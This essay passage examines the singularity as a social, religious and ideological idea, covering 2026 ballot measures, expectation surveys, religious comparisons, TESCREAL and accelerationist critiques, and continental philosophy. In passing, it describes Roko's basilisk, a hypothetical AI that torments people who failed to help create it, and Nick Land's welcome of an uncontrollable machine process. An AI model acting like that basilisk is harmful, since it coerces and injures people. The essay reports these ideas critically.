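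In September, four subscribers had already sued for the opposite reason, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). Jedlička's countermobilisation began before anyone had enforced a slowdown.

Far more people voted on data centres on November 3. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 local measures in ten states. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the rezoning even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

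Lundry calls this an affordability election, with data centres the part voters could see. Betz (2026) mentions electricity costs and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, and Mahoney (2026) adds pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) quotes an El Paso organiser who said that the people closing local schools were "also giving billions to data centers". The form of the measures supports these explanations. A town can keep a data centre off its own land, but the company may build it in the next county, where its electricity demand would affect other people but a runaway machine would be just as dangerous to the town.

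These votes may slow AI more than the open letter does, but they do not meet Jedlička's criterion, because voters were mostly reacting to present costs. Expectations still affected voters indirectly. Companies want so many data centres because they expect AI to become enormously valuable, and that demand added to voters' electricity bills.

### Who expects what

People who work on AI expect much more from it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. A Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August, and supplies some of the averages in the table.

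| | US public | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | more than half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

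The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. At 17.1 percent a year the economy would double in a little over four years, and at 5.4 percent it would take about thirteen. Even the public's figure is about twice the normal US rate, so most Americans don't expect the future to look like the present. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups differed mainly over how far AI will get by 2030, and perhaps over how useful it has been to them so far.

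The public's worries about AI are mostly about ordinary life. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 percent, followed by becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56 percent. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 people expected AI to help the economy grow without creating jobs. Neither group answered a question about a singularity. Their fears concern the future, but people could hold all of them without expecting machines to outgrow human understanding.

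The survey helps explain the pattern of 2026. Those who expected an explosion were few but unusually influential, and they wrote letters and draft laws. A much larger group expected serious but more familiar changes, and when its members got to vote, they voted on land and electricity. Jedlička's theory holds only if the first group's expectation spreads, or becomes so well established in law and government that it doesn't need to spread.

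### How well the theory holds up

Jedlička never says how strong a reaction must be before it counts as a singularity. He could reply that such thresholds can't be seen in advance, and he cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who showed why in 1978. In Granovetter's example, a hundred people are in a square. One will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for ninety-nine, so all of them end up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first rioter breaks a window and nobody joins in, even though a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

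This is a good reason not to demand a date or a percentage, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a test that historians could apply afterwards, when they can see whether the riot happened. Jedlička's criterion could serve as that test if it were stricter. An observer would have to name a decision that changed the course of AI, show that the people who made it acted because they expected a singularity, and give reasons to think that present harms would not have led to the same decision.

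By that test, the cases from 2026 are only partial. Anthropic gave evaluators access, and Amodei cited self-improvement, but he also cited the July incident, which might have been reason enough on its own. A legal speed limit on self-improvement, which Congress hasn't passed, would be a much clearer case because no harm so far calls for such a rule.

Jedlička at one point describes the social singularity as the dynamics that follow from the "anticipated or actual emergence" of the technology. This is so broad that almost any response to AI could count, including every strike over an AI system already in use. The best defence of the theory is to hold him to his narrower definition, which excludes the data-centre votes and most of the Luddites' grievances. The theory is then falsifiable, but it loses much of the history he uses to make it plausible.

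The most important objection for policy is that expecting a singularity can speed up a race as easily as slow it down. Jedlička accepts this, writing that people may accelerate the technology, constrain it or prevent it entirely. He claims only that their expectations can change its course before the threshold arrives. That is a fair reply, but it means that a treaty and an arms race would confirm his theory equally well.

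Each AI company does better by racing whether or not its rivals slow down, even though all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. Companies that believe more strongly in a singularity see more value in reaching it first but also more danger in reaching it at all, so the belief doesn't remove the temptation to race. Banks had a comparable problem until deposit insurance removed each customer's reason to join a run and withdraw their money. Evaluators inside the companies could partly reduce the incentive to race by confirming that a rival has slowed down. But insured depositors get their money back if a bank fails, whereas nobody can promise to compensate a company or a country for losing a race to superintelligence.

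## Is the singularity a religious hope or an ideology?

Jedlička asks what people do once they expect a singularity, while other critics ask why they expect one. Some see the expectation as an eschatology, a doctrine of how history ends and what follows, that restates an old religious hope in technical language. Others see it as an ideology, a set of beliefs that helps a powerful group, often by making contestable decisions look like facts of nature. The expectation could fit either description, or both, and still be correct.

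Some people mock the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase Eden mentions in his survey of the debate. Many American evangelicals believe that Christ will lift the faithful from the earth in the Rapture. Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully.

### An apocalypse without God

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, has developed the religious comparison in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Writers in this tradition also believed that God would act soon and according to a fixed plan, as in the Book of Revelation. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) traced the same structure through books by Kurzweil and the roboticist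 Hans Moravec. Kurzweil's ideas match each element only approximately.

| Element | Apocalyptic texts | Kurzweil | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt present | Evil powers rule, and good people suffer | The body limits how much people can learn, and then it dies | Nobody is to blame, and things have been improving all along |
| Imminent break | God intervenes soon, as he always planned | Exponential growth leads inevitably to the singularity | The cause is part of history, and nobody intervenes |
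| New world | God sets up a kingdom free of evil | Intelligence spreads out and turns "dumb" matter into thinking matter | No judgement separates the righteous from the wicked |
| Purified bodies | God gives people glorified, angelic bodies | People live as software, with virtual bodies, and copies bring back the dead | A person is a pattern that needs no particular body |

Apocalyptic writers and Kurzweil differ most in how they see the present. Apocalyptic writers think that the world has fallen under evil control and that only God can rescue it, while Kurzweil thinks that it has been improving for billions of years and that the same process will complete the improvement. His view is closer to postmillennialism, a hopeful strand of Protestantism that was strong in nineteenth-century America. Its followers expected to build a thousand years of peace themselves before Christ returned.

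People who fear the singularity are closer in mood to Revelation. In many AI narratives, according to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, a period of upheaval has to come before the new Eden. On the fringe there is even a form of judgement, which Kurzweil's account lacks. In 2010 a user of the internet forum LessWrong imagined a future AI that would torment people who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. This thought experiment became famous as Roko's basilisk.

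Kurzweil is open about the religious side of his work. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. In a dialogue with Bill Gates in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that this religion has no God yet but will have one once intelligence has saturated the universe and woken it up.

Geraci also claims that the West's long apocalyptic tradition led people there to want this future. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and workers brought the machines flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Robots could join the existing sacred world, and people did not need to escape into them. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other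 ways, including their industries and their science fiction, and Geraci himself asks for considerably more data.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Decades before Kurzweil, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had described the end of history as the end point of evolution. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, just after his death, he argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex, from molecules through cells and animals to people. Human thought then covers the planet in a layer he called the noosphere. Because the earth is round and finite, a growing population can't keep spreading out, so people press together, communicate more and begin to think in common. The process ends at the Omega Point, where complexity and consciousness reach their maximum.

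With computers added, this looks a lot like Kurzweil's awakened universe. But Teilhard identified Omega with God, who already exists and draws the world forward, and didn't think evolution would produce it by itself. He also insisted that people would become more fully themselves by uniting, as they do in love, and would not dissolve into the whole.

Kurzweil writes that evolution moves toward God without ever quite arriving, and in his account only the law of accelerating returns drives it. If technological growth stopped for good, he would lose his reason to expect a singularity, while his forerunner Teilhard would still have had his reason to expect Omega. Kurzweil's view is less religious than Teilhard's in this respect, because evidence about technology could refute it.

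In 1962 the Vatican warned that Teilhard's works contained ambiguities and even serious errors, although later popes quoted him with approval.

### Blessed by the algorithm

Geraci mostly studied books, while the anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how people talk about AI online. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), she collected 181 tweets containing that phrase, posted between September 2014 and October 2019. Some came from people whose videos or games had suddenly found an audience, and others from listeners who liked the songs Spotify had picked for them. In the most popular tweet, from March 2018, a Twitter vice-president reported hearing the phrase from a Lyft driver who had had a good day.

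Lyft's drivers can't see how its software assigns rides, which Singler suggests may add to their feeling that the algorithm has a will of its own. Several people tweeted about "algorithm gods", and it is often hard to tell which tweets are jokes and which express real belief. Singler uses the tweets to argue against the idea that religion fades as technology advances.

The tweets offer little evidence about the singularity itself. There are few of them, as Singler acknowledges, and they concern software that recommends songs and assigns jobs, not superintelligence. They do show that people use religious language when a system they can't inspect determines how much they earn, much as farmers have prayed for rain.

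In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler describes a spectrum between metaphorical and metaphysical talk about AI. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, speaks of the Antichrist in connection with AI, and she finds it unclear whether he means it literally. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church called Way of the Future, said more plainly in 2017 that an AI able to do everything a god can do would be a god for all practical purposes. Singler calls this a kind of Turing test for divinity.

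Singler traces most of this thinking to Western European Protestantism and its simplified idea of God as all-knowing and all-powerful. An AI that keeps getting smarter fits that description easily. It would fit a Hindu goddess such as Durga less well, because she has a specific character. But hopes for AI as a saviour are not only Christian. Singler also mentions Hindus who connect AI with Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, who is to restore the world at the end of the present dark age.

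### Does the resemblance make the forecast false?

The simplest argument from religion is that apocalyptic predictions have always failed, and the singularity is an apocalyptic prediction, so it will fail too. Geraci makes a milder version of this point in *Engineering Prophecies*, remarking that prophetic books have a poor record of bringing about apocalypses.

Past failed predictions are a fair reason to start out sceptical about the singularity, but how sceptical to be depends on which predictions it is compared with. The success rate is zero so far for predictions of Judgement Day, but a good deal higher for old dreams that engineers took up, such as flying or speaking across oceans. Choosing the right comparison requires examining what would cause the singularity, and its resemblance to the Book of Revelation is not evidence about that.

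A better argument is that enthusiasts' predictions may reflect their hopes rather than evidence. Suppose that eight out of ten enthusiasts would predict the singularity whether or not it was coming, because they badly want to live forever. Then an enthusiast's prediction should not change anyone's mind. This is a good reason to ignore enthusiasts' confidence and to distrust dates that fall within the forecaster's lifetime. The argument does not apply to Chalmers's premises or METR's measurements, which people can check regardless of what anyone hopes.

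Jonathan Gold, a professor of religion, writes in *Buddhism Can Handle the Simulation and the Singularity* (2023) that religious longing helps explain why readers end up more convinced than the evidence allows. He adds that even if people in the technology industry long for transcendence, "it doesn't mean they couldn't create it themselves".

The writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's ideas as offering a substitute to people who had lost their religious faith. Kurzweil admitted the similarity but said that he had started studying trends for a practical reason, to time his inventions. That may well be true, but it does little to support his forecasts, because whether a forecast is true doesn't depend on whether its origin was religious or practical.

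The religion scholar Randall Reed, whom Singler discusses, argues that a superintelligence might really have godlike power, so people who describe it in those terms could be right. Singler answers that such scenarios are themselves products of an apocalyptic culture. She is probably right about where they come from, but this doesn't answer Reed, whose claim is about what machines could do. In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that belief in the singularity amounts to faith because no good evidence or argument supports it. This version of the religious charge does bear on whether the belief is true, but it was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because METR and others have begun to measure whether AI speeds up AI research.

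### Commitment and missed dates

The comparison is better at explaining how believers behave. Geraci borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian David Chidester, for practices that are fraudulent as religion but still do some of what religion does, such as giving people a community and a sense of purpose. A forecast that death is about to end, and that the listener could help end it, attracts people who will rearrange their lives, whereas a forecast of cheaper solar panels attracts investors. In 2009 more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme of Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded on a NASA campus with money from Google. Interest extended beyond isolated cranks, and Geraci is right that the belief matters whether or not it is plausible.

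It had less influence on engineering. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the books.

Writers who compare the singularity to religion most often point to missed dates. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) likens futurists to Harold Camping, an American evangelist who predicted that the world would end on May 21, 2011, and then moved the date to October. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) call AI a millenarian project because the goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future.

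Unlike Camping, Kurzweil has kept the same dates, 2029 and 2045, for over twenty years, and Vinge's predicted period for the event doesn't end until 2030. The pattern is clearer across the whole field. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check for a long while.

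Forecasts have also moved earlier, which Camping's method can't explain. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT came out, the date was 2047. People who revise their dates in response to what machines can do are forecasting, even if they do it badly.

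In Altman's account, the singularity was both here and still to come. Many theologians hold the same about the kingdom of God, and their phrase for it, "already and not yet", describes his singularity well. In religion, the double claim is meant to encourage believers to live as if the new age had begun, while leaving its completion open. It is a problem in a forecast, however, because no observation could count against it.

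### What religious thinkers answer

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, treats superintelligence as a hypothesis that some researchers hold. It accepts that the danger to humanity deserves serious attention, although it describes misuse by malicious people as more pressing. Its objection is to how people might regard such a machine.

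The Vatican's central charge is idolatry. It thinks AI could be more seductive than any older idol because AI can speak, or at least seems to, while the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot speak. People who turn to AI as a greater being would be worshipping humanity, which made it, and would end up enslaved to their own work. On this view, Levandowski's test fails because power does not make a thing worthy of worship. The note quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says a craftsman is better than the idol he makes because he has life and the idol never did.

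The bishops' second disagreement is about the body, on which Kurzweil and the apocalyptic writers also differed. They say that transhumanists, who want to overcome human biological limits, tend to treat the body as an obstacle. In Catholic teaching, a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so a copied pattern would not be the person. From this point of view, Kurzweil still promises resurrection but leaves out the body that was supposed to be resurrected.

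The note also denies that machines think. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including feeling, moral judgement and relationships, while AI only performs functions, however intelligent it appears. This is a definition rather than a prediction, since nothing a machine achieved could count against it. The definition is useful in that a person's worth doesn't fall whenever a machine passes a test. But it offers no protection against the social effects of superintelligence, because a purely functional system could still run an economy or win a war.

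Pope Leo XIV gave the subject more weight than Francis had. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical has more authority than a note from two Vatican departments, so the Church has now made part of its main social teaching a question it had largely left to specialists.

Gold answers as a Buddhist and is less worried about what is real. He doubts that digital information could ever amount to sentience, but thinks people could be living in a simulation without knowing it, or could be soon. He argues that even then nothing of moral significance would be wasted, because a kind act in a simulation would still be kind.

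Buddhist tradition also has an old response to Kurzweil's central hope. Its cosmology includes gods who live in comfort for immense periods, but Buddhists don't envy them. The gods still crave, cling to what they have and eventually die, so a very long and pleasant life leaves them trapped. The Vatican and the Buddhist tradition disagree about God and the soul, but both argue that the technology, even if it worked, would not give people what they are really looking for.

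### Whose inevitability?

The Vatican's picture of people enslaved to their own work is close to one of Marx's, in which workers come to see what they have made as an alien power over them. Marx would have asked who owns what the workers made, and Davis asks the same question about the singularity.

He begins with the claim that people always develop technologies for purposes they already have. If so, a story in which AI evolves by itself, beyond anyone's control, hides the decisions of the people who fund and build it, whether the story is hopeful or fearful. The public then argues about whether the future will be good or bad and forgets to ask who chose it.

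Davis connects this with sovereignty, by which he means authority that answers to no other. States have traditionally claimed it, but he thinks corporations are now building their own. He also thinks they have a natural interest in immortality, since a corporation is a legal person that outlives its members. In the future he describes, executives would merge with their machines and no longer have to pass on their wealth and control to the next generation. He points to Google's investment in Calico, a company founded in 2013 to "solve" death, and to Thiel's support for seasteading, the building of artificial islands outside any country's territory.

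Some of this evidence looks weaker now. Davis cites barges on which Google could supposedly operate in international waters. Google said it was considering using them as floating showrooms, and it dropped the project in 2014. No technology company has founded a country, and all of them still depend on governments for power lines, contracts and courts. Davis also defines the singularity as a merger of people and machines, which is Kurzweil's version. In Good's version, machines far surpass everyone, including the people who run corporations, and it is hard to see why a corporation would find that flattering.

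His point about inevitability holds up better. Fisher and Severini describe a group they call transformationalists, who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, how people will build it, and whether it will be good or bad. But they all believe it is coming and is therefore urgent. Anyone who accepts this has already ruled out not building it, and the main question left is who should build it first, which the companies with the most computers are well placed to answer.

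This shows that the story is useful to companies, but not that they invented it for that purpose or that it is false. Oil companies, for example, benefit from the correct belief that the world will need oil next year.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader charge. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the word TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics. It stands for seven movements:

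- transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds through technology
- extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s
- singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should try to make it go well
- cosmism, in a modern form that looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines
- rationalism, in the sense of the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason without bias
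- effective altruism, which uses evidence to work out how to do the most good
- longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in members and ideas, that they supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their values go back to Anglo-American eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, repeats their distinction between two waves of eugenics. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to control who had children, including by forced sterilisation. From the late twentieth century, new genetic technologies made it possible to pursue "better" people through parents' choices instead.

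Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023) cites a 1996 email in which Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student and later a leading writer on transhumanism and superintelligence, made racist claims about intelligence. He apologised for them in 2023.

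These ideas have also influenced AI companies. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit in 2010. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described himself for a while as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

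But a movement's roots in eugenics don't settle what it believes now. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, recommends an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two of the founders of modern statistics, were eugenicists, yet researchers still widely use correlation coefficients without endorsing eugenics. For the charge to count against today's movements, critics have to show that these movements still hold eugenic beliefs, for instance that more intelligent people matter more. Some transhumanists have written things close to this. Many effective altruists, however, spend their money on mosquito nets for poor families, which is hard to reconcile with eugenics.

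The TESCREAL bundle also groups together people who oppose each other. The DAIR page lists a $665 million "TESCREAL donation" to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict AI safety rules. Gebru and Torres can reply that campaigners and builders want the same utopia and disagree only about how to reach it, which is true of some of them. But most of the political argument is about how to reach it, and a theory that groups a moratorium with a new data centre can't explain why one happens and not the other.

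Gebru and Torres's best argument is a practical one that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. Engineers can test a system designed for a defined job, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it should and should not do. Nobody can list the conditions under which a system meant to do everything should work, so its safety can't be properly tested. AI evaluators in 2026 have made some progress with general systems, but they face this same difficulty.

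The page also quotes Torres calling longtermism a "disturbing secular religion" that "actually justifies pursuing the social preferences of elites". Torres's criticism combines the two critical readings by describing longtermism as a religious commitment that benefits elites.

### Nick Land's welcome

Davis wants people to notice who is in charge, whereas the British philosopher Nick Land thinks nobody is and welcomes it. Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he developed what others later called accelerationism. His essay "Meltdown" (1994) opens with the earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", a process that begins with Renaissance trade and calculation and then reinforces itself.

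Land describes capitalism as a loop. Firms that invest their profits in better machines make larger profits, which buy better machines, and firms that don't do this disappear. He compares the loop to a mind assembling itself, and so treats capitalism and artificial intelligence as the same process. In his view, morality, democracy and regulation slow this process down. Most critics of capitalism want to strengthen these restraints, but Land wants them to fail, even though he expects "nothing human" to survive.

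Land's position is useful because he says openly what Davis accuses others of hiding. It also shows that belief in inevitability doesn't always flatter executives, since Land considers them as replaceable as anyone else. If he is right, Google's leaders don't control the process, and taking away their power would only give it to another firm.

Competition does punish firms that fall behind, but Land's account leaves out that governments have interrupted such loops before, for example by banning the slave trade, which had made many people rich. He could say that nobody will manage it this time, but he would need evidence for that forecast. And even if capital did escape, that would be no reason to welcome it, since people can believe something is unstoppable and still hope it stops.

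Land's ideas have had some influence in Silicon Valley, mostly in a softened form. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", who want to build AI as fast as possible, usually promise that people will benefit. Andreessen included Land among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023, together with Kurzweil and von Neumann, though the religious vocabulary was at least partly a joke.

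### Doubt can serve interests too

Disbelief in a singularity, like belief in it, can serve powerful people. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, made this point in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Tobacco companies spent decades spreading doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and fossil-fuel companies later did the same with climate change. They only had to keep the question open to delay regulation. Baum argued that AI companies might one day have the same motive to play down superintelligence, and that the tactic would work well because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. He thought most scepticism at the time was honest.

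Baum's argument raises a problem for the critics of ideology, because a company that says superintelligence is near may be trying to attract investors, while one that says it is far off may be trying to avoid regulation. If both statements count as evidence of a hidden interest, we can't use interests to judge which is true. People have to examine the claim itself, as they eventually did with claims about cigarettes.

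Companies' interests do predict what they will ask for, so Davis's theory that companies use the singularity to escape government control can be tested against their requests in 2026. That year, Amodei used the prospect of self-improving AI to ask for legal limits, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' open letter about slowing down. These actions fit Davis's theory poorly and Land's even worse, because leaders who ask for a slowdown should have no role in the process Land describes.

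Davis could reply that companies that help write the limits may end up deciding what counts as safe, and that small rivals may be unable to afford compliance. That would be a less visible form of corporate authority, approved by the state. But a theory that predicts both resistance to regulation and requests for it can't be disproved by either, and the critics would do better to say in advance which rules a self-interested company would never accept. One candidate is a limit that binds the leading company most tightly, with inspectors it can't dismiss and whose findings it can't edit.

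## What would become of the human subject?

While Davis asks who would control a singularity, a number of philosophers, most in the continental European tradition, ask whether the human subject would survive one. "Subject" is philosophy's word for the one who experiences, decides and can say "I". They fear that people could be alive and well fed after a singularity but no longer have thoughts or wishes of their own.

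Philosophers in this tradition argue mainly from concepts and the history of ideas, and they seldom use quantitative evidence. This approach suits the question of what a subject is, but it is much less suited to claims about how people are changing, which nearly all of these philosophers make.

### Meanings nobody can predict

*The analysis of social singularity in the digital era* (2025), by the Ukrainian philosopher Iryna Utiuzh with Konovalenko and Volkova, defines social singularity as the production of meanings that nobody can predict. A meaning here is what something counts as for the people concerned. Marriage, for example, has been an alliance between families, a sacrament and a partnership of equals, but its meaning changed slowly enough for parents to explain it to their children. In a social singularity, meanings would change too unpredictably for parents to know what to explain.

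Utiuzh and her co-authors also blame computational thinking, the habit of treating thought as step-by-step processing of data, for removing imagination, will and inner life. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because people without imagination or will should produce few new meanings, and fairly predictable ones. Machines could produce the surprising meanings instead, but then someone has to explain why people would adopt them.

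Research on teaching gives the charge little support. Ronny Scherer and colleagues (2019) pooled 105 studies of people learning to program, a very pure form of computational thinking. The learners also did better than others on tests of creative thinking and reasoning. Utiuzh could answer that such tests don't measure the inner life, but she would then need another way to tell that it is shrinking.

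In *Sotsialna Synhuliarnist* ("Social Singularity"), Utiuzh and Konovalenko (2018) predict that people in the coming age will be lonely and that attention will become the main thing they exchange. They connect the loss of morality with the "death of man" and with the force that once created Nazism. For evidence, they cite the World Health Organization's figure of more than 350 million people with depression, and they report that philosophy students don't want to read thick books.

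The figure is for a single date, so it can't show a rise, and it counts depression rather than loneliness. It also doesn't compare people who live with a lot of technology to people who live with little. The paper conflates living alone, which Utiuzh and Konovalenko call more varied and comfortable than it looks, with feeling alone, which they compare to a prison cell. Teachers were also complaining about students long before computers existed.

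### One word, several ideas

The 2018 paper connects its discussion of machines to its discussion of lonely people mostly through the word "singularity". Utiuzh and Konovalenko begin with Panov's formula, in which the rate of evolutionary crises becomes infinite around 2027. They then cite the Russian writer A. V. Boldachev, who takes that infinity as a sign that economic, political and cultural systems will dissolve or move into information technology. They turn next to the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, who uses "singularity" for a single being that is open to others without merging with them. The paper ends with a quotation that calls morality "singular", meaning that it appears in some cases and vanishes in others.

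Each of these steps moves to a different topic. Panov's crises are not evidence about whether individuals are lonely, and a lonely population would not be evidence for his date. The authors could say that they are only drawing an analogy, since in every case something stops being predictable. That is fair, but evidence about one case would still not be evidence about another.

*Globalization and Singularity* uses "singularity" in yet another way, for a new human type that has no fixed identity, is hard to predict, and joins with others in networks and swarms. In at least one respect, though, people are becoming easier to predict. Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that a computer could tell Democrats from Republicans in 85 percent of cases from their Facebook likes alone. People may feel less bound by social roles than their grandparents did and still be more predictable to a company.

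The most influential philosophical use of "singularity" comes from Gilles Deleuze's *The Logic of Sense* (1969). Deleuze began with mathematics. The curve y = x³ − 3x rises until x = −1, falls until x = 1 and then rises again. At x = 0 it stops bending downward and starts bending upward. Anyone who knows these three points can sketch the whole curve, because it changes direction or bend only there. Deleuze would call the three points singular and the rest ordinary.

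This curve is finite everywhere. The hyperbola 1/(T − t) goes to infinity at T but has no turning point or inflection point before it. A curve can therefore have a singularity in one sense but not the other. Of the authors discussed so far, Korotayev comes closest to Deleuze, because he interprets the singularity as the point where a long acceleration turns into a slowdown.

Epoché Magazine's *Deleuze on Problems, Singularities, and Events* explains Deleuze's idea of an event with a pot of water on a stove. As the water heats up, its temperature, surface tension, appearance and danger to the touch change gradually. When it boils, they all start to behave differently at about the same time. Deleuze calls these turning points singularities, and a cluster of them an event. He finds singularities in people too, as "points of tears and joy, sickness and health", but he describes them as "pre-individual,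 non-personal". The turning points come first, and the person takes shape around them. Borum, in *The Notion of 'Singularity' in the Work of Gilles Deleuze*, says that singularity replaces generality in Deleuze's thought. On this approach, we would describe a person by what makes them weep or lose their temper rather than by the class they belong to.

| Who uses the word | What a singularity is | Example |
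| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge | The arrival of minds greater than ours | A superintelligence |
| Panov | The date at which a formula for crises gives infinity | About 2027 |
| Deleuze | A turning point that comes before any person or thing | Water coming to the boil |
| Nancy | A single being, open to others | One individual |
| *Globalization and Singularity* | A person without a fixed identity | A member of a swarm |

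For Deleuze, every subject consists partly of singularities, so a singularity in his sense could hardly abolish the subject. There are also countless singularities, and most have nothing to do with computers. Deleuze offers little help to anyone who mourns the "death of man," because he didn't believe in a self-contained subject.

Deleuze offers Utiuzh and her co-authors something better than the shared word "singularity". For him, sense belongs with events and exists before anybody puts it into words, so a society that kept producing unforeseen meanings might be passing through the kind of turning point he describes. The example of boiling water suggests that researchers could test this by checking whether birth rates, friendships, working hours and vocabulary all began to behave differently in the same few years. Utiuzh and her co-authors would need a result like that to show that a social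 singularity has begun.

### Haraway's compost

The 2025 article also draws on the American theorist Donna Haraway, who calls the present and coming age the "Chthulucene". In *Anthropocene, Capitalocene, Plantationocene, Chthulucene*, Haraway (2015) uses the word to evoke earthly powers such as Gaia and Pachamama. She says it doesn't come from Cthulhu, the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's monster, and points out the different spelling, though the resemblance makes the word seem suited to a story about the end of humanity.

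She hopes for "rich multispecies assemblages that include people" and writes, "I am a compost-ist, not a posthuman-ist". All living things, including humans, become compost. She does expect a break, after which things "will not be like what came before", but she attributes it to extinction, pollution and the loss of places where species can recover. She thinks nothing can flourish again on the basis of "myths of immortality", which rules out Kurzweil's future.

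Haraway would like the human population to fall to two or three billion over a couple of centuries, through fewer births and closer ties among people who aren't related. Her essay is about how many people there should be and how they should live with other species, so it can't support the claim that the human subject is disappearing.

### Disappearing by success

The French theorist Jean Baudrillard thought that humans were disappearing. In *Why Hasn't Everything Disappeared?*, an extract from one of his last books, Baudrillard (2011) distinguishes this from extinction, which happens to animals naturally. He thought humans had invented their own way of disappearing.

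His argument depends on a contrast between people and technical objects. People never realise all their possibilities, and for him this is what makes them human, whereas a technical object uses up its possibilities and then goes beyond them. If technology let people fulfil all their potential, they would lose what separated them from their machines. The world would run perfectly without anyone to imagine or understand it.

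If a novelist had software that could write, in an afternoon, every book she might ever have written, she would no longer have to choose a few and give up the rest, which was part of what made her a novelist. Baudrillard insisted that people disappear in this way because they want to use all their powers, to the point of "abolishing death", and not because they have a death wish. Kurzweil describes much the same process and considers it a triumph.

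No technology could let a person fulfil all their possibilities, because many of them exclude one another. A woman who spends her twenties becoming a concert pianist can't also spend them becoming a surgeon. Copying her would only produce two women, each with one past. Baudrillard could reply that a feeling of unlimited possibility is enough to damage the subject, but that is a claim about psychology, and he offered no evidence for it.

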